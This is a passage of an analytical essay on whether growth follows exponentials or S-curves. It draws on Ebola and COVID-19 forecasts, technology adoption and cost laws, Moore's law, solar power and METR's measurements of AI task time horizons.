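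The range is widest when the reproduction number is close to 1. At 1.1, an outbreak grows 2.6-fold in ten rounds of infection, while at 0.9 it shrinks by almost two-thirds. Early estimates are seldom precise enough to distinguish the two. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* describes a model that mostly predicted falling deaths when fitted to data up to 1 April 2020. Three weeks later, with more data, its estimates no longer showed whether the reproduction number was above or below 1, and its forecasts varied enormously.

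### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, as Ebola spread through West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection that became notorious. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, used a spreadsheet model that moved people day by day from susceptible to infected, infectious and recovered. The model divided patients into three groups: those in treatment units, those at home with precautions that included safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation.

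A patient in the model is infectious for six days. Without isolation, each patient infects 0.3 people a day, or 1.8 in total. The rate is 0.02 a day in a treatment unit and 0.03 at home with precautions. One scenario begins with 18% of patients in these two safer settings, which gives a reproduction number of about 1.5 averaged over all patients. If 70% of patients are in those settings, the reproduction number is about 0.65, and the epidemic dies out roughly as fast as it grew.

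Combined cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. If nothing changed, Meltzer and colleagues projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after multiplying by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. Newspapers preferred the larger figure. The gap between the two figures reflected only the correction for unreported cases, not uncertainty about the growth rate. In a check about two weeks ahead, the model's projections had been 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. The researchers suggested that projections might be better limited to about three months, but this one covered nearly five.

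The CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the original projections with the cases reported by 27 December. Neither set of figures includes a correction for unreported cases.

| Country | Projected without further action | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection was 28 times too high for Liberia. Other researchers also misjudged which country was closer to its turning point. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, found no sign by the end of August that transmission was slowing in Liberia, but thought it might have dropped to the critical level in Sierra Leone by July. According to CDC, weekly cases peaked in Liberia in mid-September and in Sierra Leone only in November. At the end of October, about six weeks after Liberia's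 peak, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, still saw only "some evidence" of slower growth there. Late and incomplete reports can make a peak hard to recognize even after it has happened.

### When a warning is allowed to fail

The usual defence of the Ebola projection is that it described what would happen without further action, so action that prevented that outcome would not make it wrong. A great deal of further action followed. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) lists new treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in behaviour. When the projection came out, CDC director Tom Frieden told the *New York Times* that he expected current efforts to prevent the worst case, according to International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014).

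This defence is sound, but it means that the outcome can neither refute nor confirm the projection. It also doesn't show that the warning prevented the disaster. Liberia's weekly cases peaked before CDC published its figures, so the publication can't have caused that turn. Changes in Liberians' own behaviour were probably a large part of the cause. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that the networks of contact through which the virus spread became about 19% less dense during the epidemic in both countries.

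Sierra Leone fits the defence less well. If the projection assumed no extra help, the help that arrived should have kept the real total below it, but the real total was higher. Better reporting could explain the excess, because CDC lowered its correction for missing cases from 2.5 to 2 in the meantime, and with those corrections both totals come to about 19,000. Even so, Sierra Leone ended the year roughly where the model had projected it would be without extra help, which suggests that either the model underestimated growth there or the help had achieved little by then.

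### The American COVID-19 forecasts of 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, made the opposite mistake. SIR-type models were projecting millions of deaths in the United States and Europe, largely because they left out how people would react. As *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* recounts, IHME instead fitted a curve to deaths. Its researchers trusted death counts more than case counts because testing was patchy. They used a symmetrical bell-shaped curve for daily deaths in each state, with places already past their peak, such as Wuhan, as a guide to its shape.

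The table shows how IHME's forecast of total American deaths in the first wave changed. The April figures come from IHME statements reprinted by two news sites, Manchester Ink Link and The Daily Wire. The figure for 4 May comes from Dyer's *BMJ* news report *Covid-19*, and the last one comes from IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020).

| Date of forecast | Deaths | 95% interval |
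| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| Early April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |
| 20 May | 143,357 | 115,378 to 207,364 |

The United States passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April, less than two weeks after IHME forecast that total for the entire wave. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports more than 125,000 deaths by 1 July and says the forecast was reportedly influential in the White House. By the end of August the total was about 183,000, above every interval IHME published before May. Of the four forecasts from March and April, the one with the narrowest interval was also the furthest from the actual total.

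IHME's forecasts were conditional too, since they assumed that all states would keep strict social distancing until at least the end of May. IHME (2020) warned on 5 April that the epidemic would become dramatically worse if people relaxed their distancing. When IHME doubled its forecast in May, Emmanuela Gakidou, one of its lead modellers, said the main reason was the end of distancing.

But the condition can't account for the whole error. People usually die of COVID-19 several weeks after catching it, so most of those who died in late April had caught the virus before any state reopened. IHME's researchers, quoted by GeekWire, also acknowledged that many states had "flatter and thus longer epidemic peaks" and that deaths were not falling very quickly afterwards. A symmetrical curve falls as fast as it rose. There is no reason to expect this of an epidemic that grew freely and then shrank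 under a partial lockdown, because different things determine the two slopes.

IHME replaced the curve with a model that included transmission, and the intervals it produced in May contained the outcome. In June its director, Christopher Murray, said he hoped to see the new model "proven wrong by the swift actions governments and individuals take". That is a reasonable hope for a public health official, but forecasts are very hard to score when people may act on them and change the outcome.

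### How far apart ceilings can be

Suppose a forecaster has weekly case totals for the first six weeks of an outbreak. The columns below show two logistic curves, with ceilings of 10,000 and 100,000, and a pure exponential. The three curves' initial growth rates differ by less than 4%.

| Week | Ceiling 10,000 | Ceiling 100,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 220 | 218 | 218 |
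| 4 | 476 | 471 | 472 |
| 6 | 1,002 | 1,014 | 1,018 |
| 9 | 2,699 | 3,159 | 3,230 |
| 12 | 5,510 | 9,408 | 10,247 |
| 18 | 9,312 | 51,280 | 103,000 |
| 24 | 9,933 | 91,400 | 1,040,000 |

For the first six weeks, all three columns agree to within 2%, and no epidemic has data precise enough to show a difference that small. Ebola counts may have missed more than half of all cases, and a slight improvement in reporting from one week to the next would hide the difference. By week 9, the lower S-curve has reached 27% of its ceiling and is 15% below the higher one, which a careful forecaster might notice. The higher S-curve and the exponential are still only 2% apart, so ruling out a ceiling of 10,000 would not show whether there is a ceiling at 100,000.

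*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994), which Modis wrote with the mathematician Alain Debecker, used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to derive a rule of thumb for how accurately an S-curve's ceiling can be estimated. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. The estimates are much worse when the data cover less of the curve. When they covered only the first fifth, a fit with a 10% lower growth rate could have twice the ceiling.

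The rule assumes that the growth is logistic. In *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, Debecker and Modis (2020) give figures that can be used to test this assumption, although that was not their purpose. For 26 countries and regions, they fitted one logistic curve to confirmed cases up to the day of the peak and another to the entire first wave. According to their earlier work, the ceilings from the shorter series should have been accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence.

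Only two or three of the 26 should therefore have missed by more than that. In fact, 13 of the later ceilings were more than 20% higher. Britain's went from 135,829 to 285,564, and Ireland's also more than doubled, while those of Spain and South Korea barely changed. None of the 26 fell. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so the method was biased. Modis had already warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and said that he usually compensated by trying several fits and keeping the highest ceiling.

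Debecker and Modis interpret the gap differently. They think lockdowns flattened the curves and may have increased the number of infections by doing so, since lower growth rates went with higher ceilings both in their simulations and across countries. The simulations don't support this, because the correlation in them comes from curve fitting. An error that makes the fitted growth rate too low also makes the ceiling too high. The correlation across countries could also arise from late lockdowns, since countries that waited until the virus was widespread would be expected to have both more infections and a longer decline. Daud (2021), in *Comment on "Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19"*, found that studies of the question contradicted one another. In the SIR model, however, a lasting reduction in transmission always lowers the total number of infections.

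Even the later ceilings were soon out of date. Britain had recorded about 2.5 million cases by the end of 2020, almost nine times the ceiling for its first wave, though more testing accounts for part of the increase. Modis could reply that a logistic forecast holds only under what he calls natural circumstances, which include only the kinds of event that already occurred during the period the data cover. A country's first lockdown, or the end of it, isn't one of them. That is a fair limit on the method, but it means the method has no value when something new is about to stop the growth.

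Better data would not necessarily help, as Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, shows in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but a real process can be S-shaped without being logistic. Armstrong replaced x/K, the term that holds back growth in the logistic equation, with several other damping terms. Some were weaker than the logistic term at first, some were stronger, and one switched on only later. He gave all the curves the same starting value and initial slope. They behaved much alike near the start, then turned at very different times and levelled off at very different heights.

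Damping that starts later is the most troublesome case. Until it starts, the curve is exactly exponential, so even perfectly precise data contain no trace of the ceiling. A lockdown is roughly this kind of damping. Armstrong's own example is the spread of a new product, where the earliest buyers may be enthusiasts who behave quite unlike everyone else. If so, their purchases don't indicate how many other people will want the product.

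He suggests estimating the ceiling from outside the data, by asking what would eventually stop growth. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and R0 gives a tighter limit. He uses 1 − 1/R0, but in the SIR model that is the turning point, and the final total is higher. Even if the ceiling is known, the date of the turn is uncertain because it depends on how the damping builds up. Still, estimating the ceiling this way is a better use of a forecaster's time than fitting another curve.

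### What "running its course" leaves open

The SIR model supports the view that pandemics end on their own, since the number of infections in the model eventually falls to zero, however large R0 is. In reality, immunity can fade and viruses can change, so COVID-19 is still circulating, although each of its waves ended.

Knowing that an epidemic will follow an S-curve is not enough to predict its size. With Althaus's estimate of 2.53 for R0 in Sierra Leone, and no change in anyone's behaviour, the SIR model predicts that Ebola would have infected about 90% of the population. *Understanding Ebola* cites another estimate, of 1.4, which implies about 51%. Sierra Leone eventually reported around 14,000 cases among some six million people, or about 0.23%. The total follows an S-curve in all three cases, but the largest outcome is almost 400 times the smallest.

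Knowing that growth must eventually stop does not help anyone decide what to do while cases are still rising steeply. Meltzer and colleagues calculated what would happen if health workers gradually raised the share of patients in treatment units to 70%, starting on different dates. The epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day if they started on 23 September 2014, and at 4,178 if they started a month later. It ended in both scenarios. But if cases double every 20 days, a 30-day delay allows one and a half doublings, which alone nearly triples the number of people who are ill when the response begins.

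## Technological change as a series of S-curves

Adoption of a technology, meaning the share of people or firms that use it, has a limit known in advance, as an epidemic does. The share of people with a computer cannot exceed 100%, but nobody can work out from that limit how fast or how cheap computers will become.

The debate about the Singularity often mixes the two, as when Modis and Kurzweil disagreed over whether the number of internet users mattered.

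### How a technology spreads

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry modelled new technologies as substitutes for old ones, such as synthetic fibres for natural ones. As Modis notes, they used the logistic curve. They fixed its ceiling at 100%:

f/(1 − f) = e^(r(t − t₀))

Here f is the new technology's share of the market, and t₀ is the date at which it reaches half. The left side is the ratio of new to old, which grows exponentially throughout, so it makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale even while f levels off. Going from 10% to 90% of the market multiplies the ratio by 81, which takes about 4.4/r years.

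Fixing the ceiling makes forecasting much easier, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Fisher and Pry justified this by assuming that a technology with a few per cent of the market will take the rest. This often happens, but nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today.

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published the best-known measured case of a technology spreading along an S-curve, that of hybrid corn in the United States. Hybrid corn, bred by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn, but farmers have to buy new seed every year. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of each state's corn land planted with hybrids. In Iowa the share rose from about 10% in 1936 to about 90% four years later. Alabama reached 10% only in the late 1940s, and its share then rose about half as fast. Griliches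 explained these differences by profit. Seed companies first bred hybrids for the states where they could sell the most, and farmers switched sooner where hybrids added more to their income.

He allowed the ceiling to be below 100%, as it was in much of the South, apparently because hybrids weren't profitable on poorer land. A ceiling that depends on profit can rise as the product improves. When Robert Dixon returned to the data in 1980, hybrids had taken over nearly all the corn land in those states too.

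Fisher and Pry's equation can't explain how a technology gets its first users, since a share of zero stays at zero. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass had proposed a model with buyers who need no example to follow:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The constant p is the rate at which people buy on their own initiative or because of advertising, and qF is the increase in that rate from seeing other people with the product. If p is zero, this is the logistic equation. Typical values for consumer products are about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, sales peak after about six years, when 46% of the eventual buyers have bought.

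While sales are still climbing, nobody knows how many people will eventually buy. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that curves fitted to early sales tend to put this number, the curve's ceiling, not far above the number who have already bought. Debecker and Modis's COVID-19 curves were also biased towards low ceilings.

### How costs fall

Falling costs have no obvious limit comparable to the point at which a technology runs out of new buyers. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six forecasting rules, using 10 to 39 years of data on the production and inflation-adjusted unit cost of each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer.

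One forecasting rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was a rule that Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The remaining rules used annual production, combined several factors or added a delay to Wright's law. To score the rules, the researchers fitted each one to the data up to each past year and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed.

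Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's.

Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt), as in Moore's law, and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

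The predictions differ once a market fills up. For example, an industry that has made 100 million machines and now sells a steady 10 million a year needs 10 years to double its cumulative production, then 20 years to double it again, then 40. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling, it falls by 20% in the first decade and by another 20% over the next two decades. Under Moore's law, the decline would not slow. An S-curve in adoption may therefore slow the fall in cost, but it doesn't set a lower limit. The 62 technologies are a poor test of this because their annual production rarely declined.

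They also can't show that costs fall exponentially forever, because none of the six rules was an S-curve and no series covered more than 39 years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled cost as a steady downward trend with random shocks that accumulate. They used data on 53 technologies to derive a formula for how quickly forecast errors grow, which lets a forecaster put a realistic range around the trend.

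### Steps instead of smooth curves

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked for S-curves in the performance of 14 technologies. They mostly found that performance stayed flat for years and then improved sharply, in a series of steps. This makes a plateau hard to interpret. In a later summary, they describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years, lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, and then improved enough to regain it.

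Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a forecasting model based on the staircase. The model, called Step And Wait, estimates the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes. They tested it on 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries and computer memory, by holding back the last five years of data and trying to forecast those years. On a logarithmic scale, the median error was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 for a logistic curve, 0.28 for the Bass model and 0.45 for an exponential. Assuming no change gave 0.24, a lower error than every smooth curve.

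Nagy and colleagues found that exponentials forecast fairly well, but they used costs for whole industries, where the sudden improvements of many firms average out. Sood and colleagues followed the single best product on sale, which may not improve for years. A five-year test also favours the assumption of no change, which would forecast very badly over fifty years.

### How soon the next technology arrives

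Kurzweil's claim that successive S-curves add up to lasting exponential growth can be checked with invented numbers. In this example, each new technology raises performance tenfold before it levels off, and the first successor completes its gain after five years. The table shows when performance reaches each level if each later gain takes as long as the one before it, twice as long or half as long.

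| Performance | Intervals stay at 5 years | Intervals double | Intervals halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | year 5 | year 5 | year 5 |
| 100 | year 10 | year 15 | year 7.5 |
| 1,000 | year 15 | year 35 | year 8.75 |
| 10,000 | year 20 | year 75 | year 9.4 |
| 100,000 | year 25 | year 155 | year 9.7 |

With constant intervals, performance doubles about every 18 months, so the whole series is exponential even though every technology in it levels off. With halving intervals, performance reaches infinity at year 10. It rises tenfold each time the remaining time halves, so it is proportional to (10 − t)^(−3.32), because 2 to the power 3.32 is 10. With doubling intervals, performance is proportional to (t + 5)^3.32, so it grows without limit but at a falling percentage rate. In Moravec's rule, the power p is about 1.3 for halving intervals and about 0.7 for doubling intervals.

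Kurzweil and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how soon successors arrive, but the size of each gain also matters. If the first gain multiplied performance by 10 and each later gain were the square root of the previous one (3.2, then 1.8), performance would never exceed 100 times its starting level, however quickly the successors came. Modis's small S-curves inside a large one follow this pattern.

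Sood and colleagues have some evidence that the intervals between improvements are shrinking. Incandescent lamps improved about every 20 years on average, and LEDs improved more than once every four years. Across the 25 technologies, recent ones improved faster than old ones. Part of that difference comes from the sample, because many of the oldest technologies are lamps and batteries while several of the newest store or transmit data. But the pattern also appears within lighting alone, where estimated growth was about 1% a year for incandescent lamps and 9% for LEDs.

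Lighting also shows why shorter intervals needn't last. Sood and colleagues measured lamps by their efficiency, the light they give per watt, which has a ceiling. White light of acceptable quality can't go much above 300 lumens per watt, and the best LED lamps on sale already give more than 200, so less than one doubling remains.

In other fields, such as genome sequencing, successor technologies have arrived very quickly. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), the Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, whereas sequencing a genome to research quality now costs less than $500. The cost has halved about 22 times in a little over two decades, though this comparison overstates the improvement because the project also had to develop much of its own technology.

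### The airspeed record

Several successive aviation technologies raised the airspeed record before it stopped rising. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the record as an example of technological progress that levelled off (a sigmoid is an S-curve). The table gives rounded official records.

| Year | Record, km/h | Engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1906 | 40 | piston and propeller |
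| 1939 | 760 | piston and propeller |
| 1945 | 980 | jet |
| 1956 | 1,820 | jet |
| 1965 | 3,330 | jet |
| 1976 | 3,530 | jet |

Propeller planes levelled off as an S-curve would suggest. Fifty years after the 1939 record, the fastest piston-engined plane had reached only about 850 km/h. Jets took over, as Kurzweil's cascade requires, and the speed record doubled about every 12 years between 1939 and 1965. But no plane has broken the record that an American SR-71 spy plane set in July 1976. Had the earlier trend continued, the record would now be about 100,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

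Astral Codex Ten explains that the last generation of engines reached its limit and that nobody had enough economic reason to develop a better one. The lack of economic reason seems more important, because a faster technology already existed. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, though it doesn't hold the official record because a bomber had to carry it into the air. But rockets were no use for ordinary flying, and even the supersonic airliner Concorde, which could fly at about 2,200 km/h, stopped flying in 2003. In January 2025 an American company, Boom, flew a prototype for a new supersonic airliner at just over the speed of sound, less than half the speed of the SR-71.

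The limit on aircraft speed therefore came mainly from what governments and airlines would pay for. The records up to 1965 show no sign of this limit, but a forecaster could have asked whether anyone would buy a plane twice as fast.

### Moore's law

Chip makers doubled transistor density at a regular pace for half a century, but this took a steeply rising research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The increase means that the industry doubled its research effort about every ten years to keep doubling density every two.

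If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, each researcher now achieves an eighteenth as much as in the early 1970s. An industry with only as many researchers as it had then would need about 36 years for its next doubling instead of two. In terms of the earlier table, the growing number of researchers kept the intervals constant when they would otherwise have lengthened.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) objects that nothing in Bloom and colleagues' data supports this assumption of proportionality. Researchers may, for example, duplicate one another's work. If progress depends only on the square root of their number, an 18-fold increase should have made progress about four times as fast, and research has become about four times harder instead of 18. If the number of researchers made no difference, the figures would be no evidence that ideas are harder to find. This is implausible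 for chips, because firms kept paying for the extra people. It is therefore fairly safe to say that research productivity has fallen, but much less clear by how much.

The regular pace was also partly deliberate. Sood and colleagues note that Moore himself suggested companies invested heavily to meet the pace his law predicted before their competitors did.

Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that gains in the density, power use and cost of chips have "slowed to a crawl", even though the industry can't build factories fast enough to meet demand. imec's *Is Moore’s law dead?* explains that printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light still allows smaller transistors, but at a much higher cost. According to Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the cost of a transistor was almost flat for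 years but is now rising with N2 and A16, the newest manufacturing processes of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

Some of these claims depend on how the analyst treats inflation. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* gives an example in which density rises 7% in two years while general prices rise 8.2%, and concludes that a transistor must become more expensive. If the cost of making a chip of a given size only keeps pace with inflation, the transistor does become more expensive in nominal terms, but it becomes more than 6% cheaper in real terms, which is how Nagy and colleagues measure cost. Any real increase would have to come from more complex manufacturing, which TechInsights says raises costs faster than general inflation. *Below the Surface* treats physical limits and rising costs as causes that operate together and are hard to separate.

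Kurzweil was roughly right about when Moore's law would falter, but no technology has replaced the silicon transistor. Designers instead get more computing from specialized processors and from joining several pieces of silicon in one package. These methods can keep computing power per dollar rising for some time after transistors stop getting cheaper. Whether they count as a new S-curve is a matter of definition, and only the size and speed of the gains still to come are relevant to the Singularity.

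### Solar power

Solar power is the standard example of forecasters predicting a limit too early. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual yearly solar installations with scenarios from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In successive editions, the scenarios showed yearly installations levelling off or falling, but they kept rising.

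According to rounded industry figures, the world installed about 17 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2010, which brought the total to about 40 GW. By the end of 2025 the total was about 2,900 GW. It would have been about 300 GW if annual installations had stayed at their 2010 level.

The IEA can reply that its scenarios show what would follow from governments' policies and are not forecasts, much as defenders of the Ebola projection did. But policy was only part of the process. Subsidies increased production, which made panels cheaper, as Wright's law predicts. Cheaper panels then sold in places with smaller subsidies or none. A scenario in which installations level off whenever current policies run out leaves out much of that reinforcing loop.

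Nagy and colleagues did better by extending the trend in cost. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. They also estimated that large installations cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the 2020 average for large solar plants at 5.7 cents, which is higher but well within the range. By 2024 the average was 4.3 cents, compared with about 2.6 on the trend line, though inflation since the forecast accounts for part of the gap. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 cents (too cheap for any rival to match) to 11 cents (twice the price of coal power when they wrote).

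Astral Codex Ten exaggerates in saying that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Installations rose by more than 80% in 2023, by about a third in 2024 and by only about 10% in 2025, to roughly 650 GW. In late 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast a slight fall for 2026. Growth has seemed to level off many times before, so a slowdown is weak evidence of a ceiling, but this time growth slowed because China, which installs about half of the world's panels, stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar projects in June 2025.

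Solar power's share of electricity also has a ceiling that is now quite close. The share was about 7% in 2024, and output had been doubling about every three years. After four more doublings, output would exceed the world's present electricity consumption, so growth at that rate can't last much more than a decade unless demand for electricity soars. The cost of solar power could keep falling after that, but under Wright's law it would fall more slowly.

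## Which curve AI capabilities have followed

Ability has no natural unit, unlike speed, price or light per watt, so anyone who asks whether AI is on an exponential or an S-curve has to choose a scale first. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. Its graph of these time horizons has become the best-known evidence that AI progress is exponential.

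### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer step by step, seem to fail more from trouble stringing many actions together than from a lack of knowledge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the time human experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

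By 2026 the suite had 228 tasks, most of them in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes the procedure. Software engineers typically make about four attempts in total at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get enough valid times and uses an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times on its own, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI took.

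For each system, METR fits the curve

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If β is about 0.69, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. With that β, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours completes 67% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

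At its 50% horizon, a system can do roughly half of the tasks fairly reliably and can't do most of the others at all, rather than having an even chance at each one. If repeated attempts were independent, METR's curve would imply that a system either always succeeds or always fails at about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the real share was 83%.

### From thirty seconds to a working week

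*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives METR's estimates for models up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The last row comes from the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
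| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

The horizon grew almost 2,000-fold over the whole table, or by about eleven doublings. The doubling time depends on the starting date. METR originally estimated seven months for models since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, gave 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is a little too short.

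On a logarithmic scale the line therefore bends upwards. This could be the start of hyperbolic growth or a single change from a slower exponential to a faster one. Such a change may have happened because companies began to train reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The highest estimates in the series are too uncertain to settle the matter. METR needs plenty of tasks that a system fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, but METR's longest tasks took people only about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. The 12-hour estimate for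 Opus 4.6 is the last one comfortably below that limit, and even it is very rough.

METR extended its tests in November 2026 with a study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months.

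Those figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier series. An increase from 16 hours in the spring to 40 hours when Astra came out in September is about one doubling every four months. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no shorter than METR's January figure, so it is not evidence of hyperbolic growth.

### The S-curve that forecast a ceiling of a few hours

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the data supported levelling off about as well as exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

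h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

In this equation, h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The result is a logistic curve with a ceiling of γ. METR had also tried such a curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this date implies a value for the ceiling, γ. METR's estimates at the time were about 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and about 2.3 hours for GPT-5, released that August. The ceiling must therefore have been between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

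Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the newest model in their data, and METR's January 2026 table listed its time horizon as 5.3 hours. GPT-5.2 later reached about 6 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. These figures exceed the forecast ceiling partly because METR revised its task suite, which raised GPT-5's time horizon from 2.3 hours to about 3. Raising the ceiling in proportion would put it at 6 hours at most. Given the noise in the measurements, Opus 4.6 alone might not have disproved a 6-hour ceiling, but Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and Astra at about 40 leave little doubt that it was too low. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast first among mistaken predictions that a trend would flatten, ahead of the solar scenarios.

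Ge and colleagues' curve missed partly because they minimized the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the squared error, while predicting zero for GPT-4's four minutes adds only 16. A handful of models from about one year therefore determined the curve, and the steady growth of the preceding five years hardly affected it. As a result, the curve's ceiling was not far above the newest data, the same bias as in early fits to COVID-19 cases and product sales.

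They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Base ability, b, comes mainly from training larger models on more data. The reasoning term, r, is zero for models without reasoning, so growth can speed up when reasoning arrives. Each term follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model, and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over as the main source of growth just as base ability was levelling off, and together they looked like one exponential.

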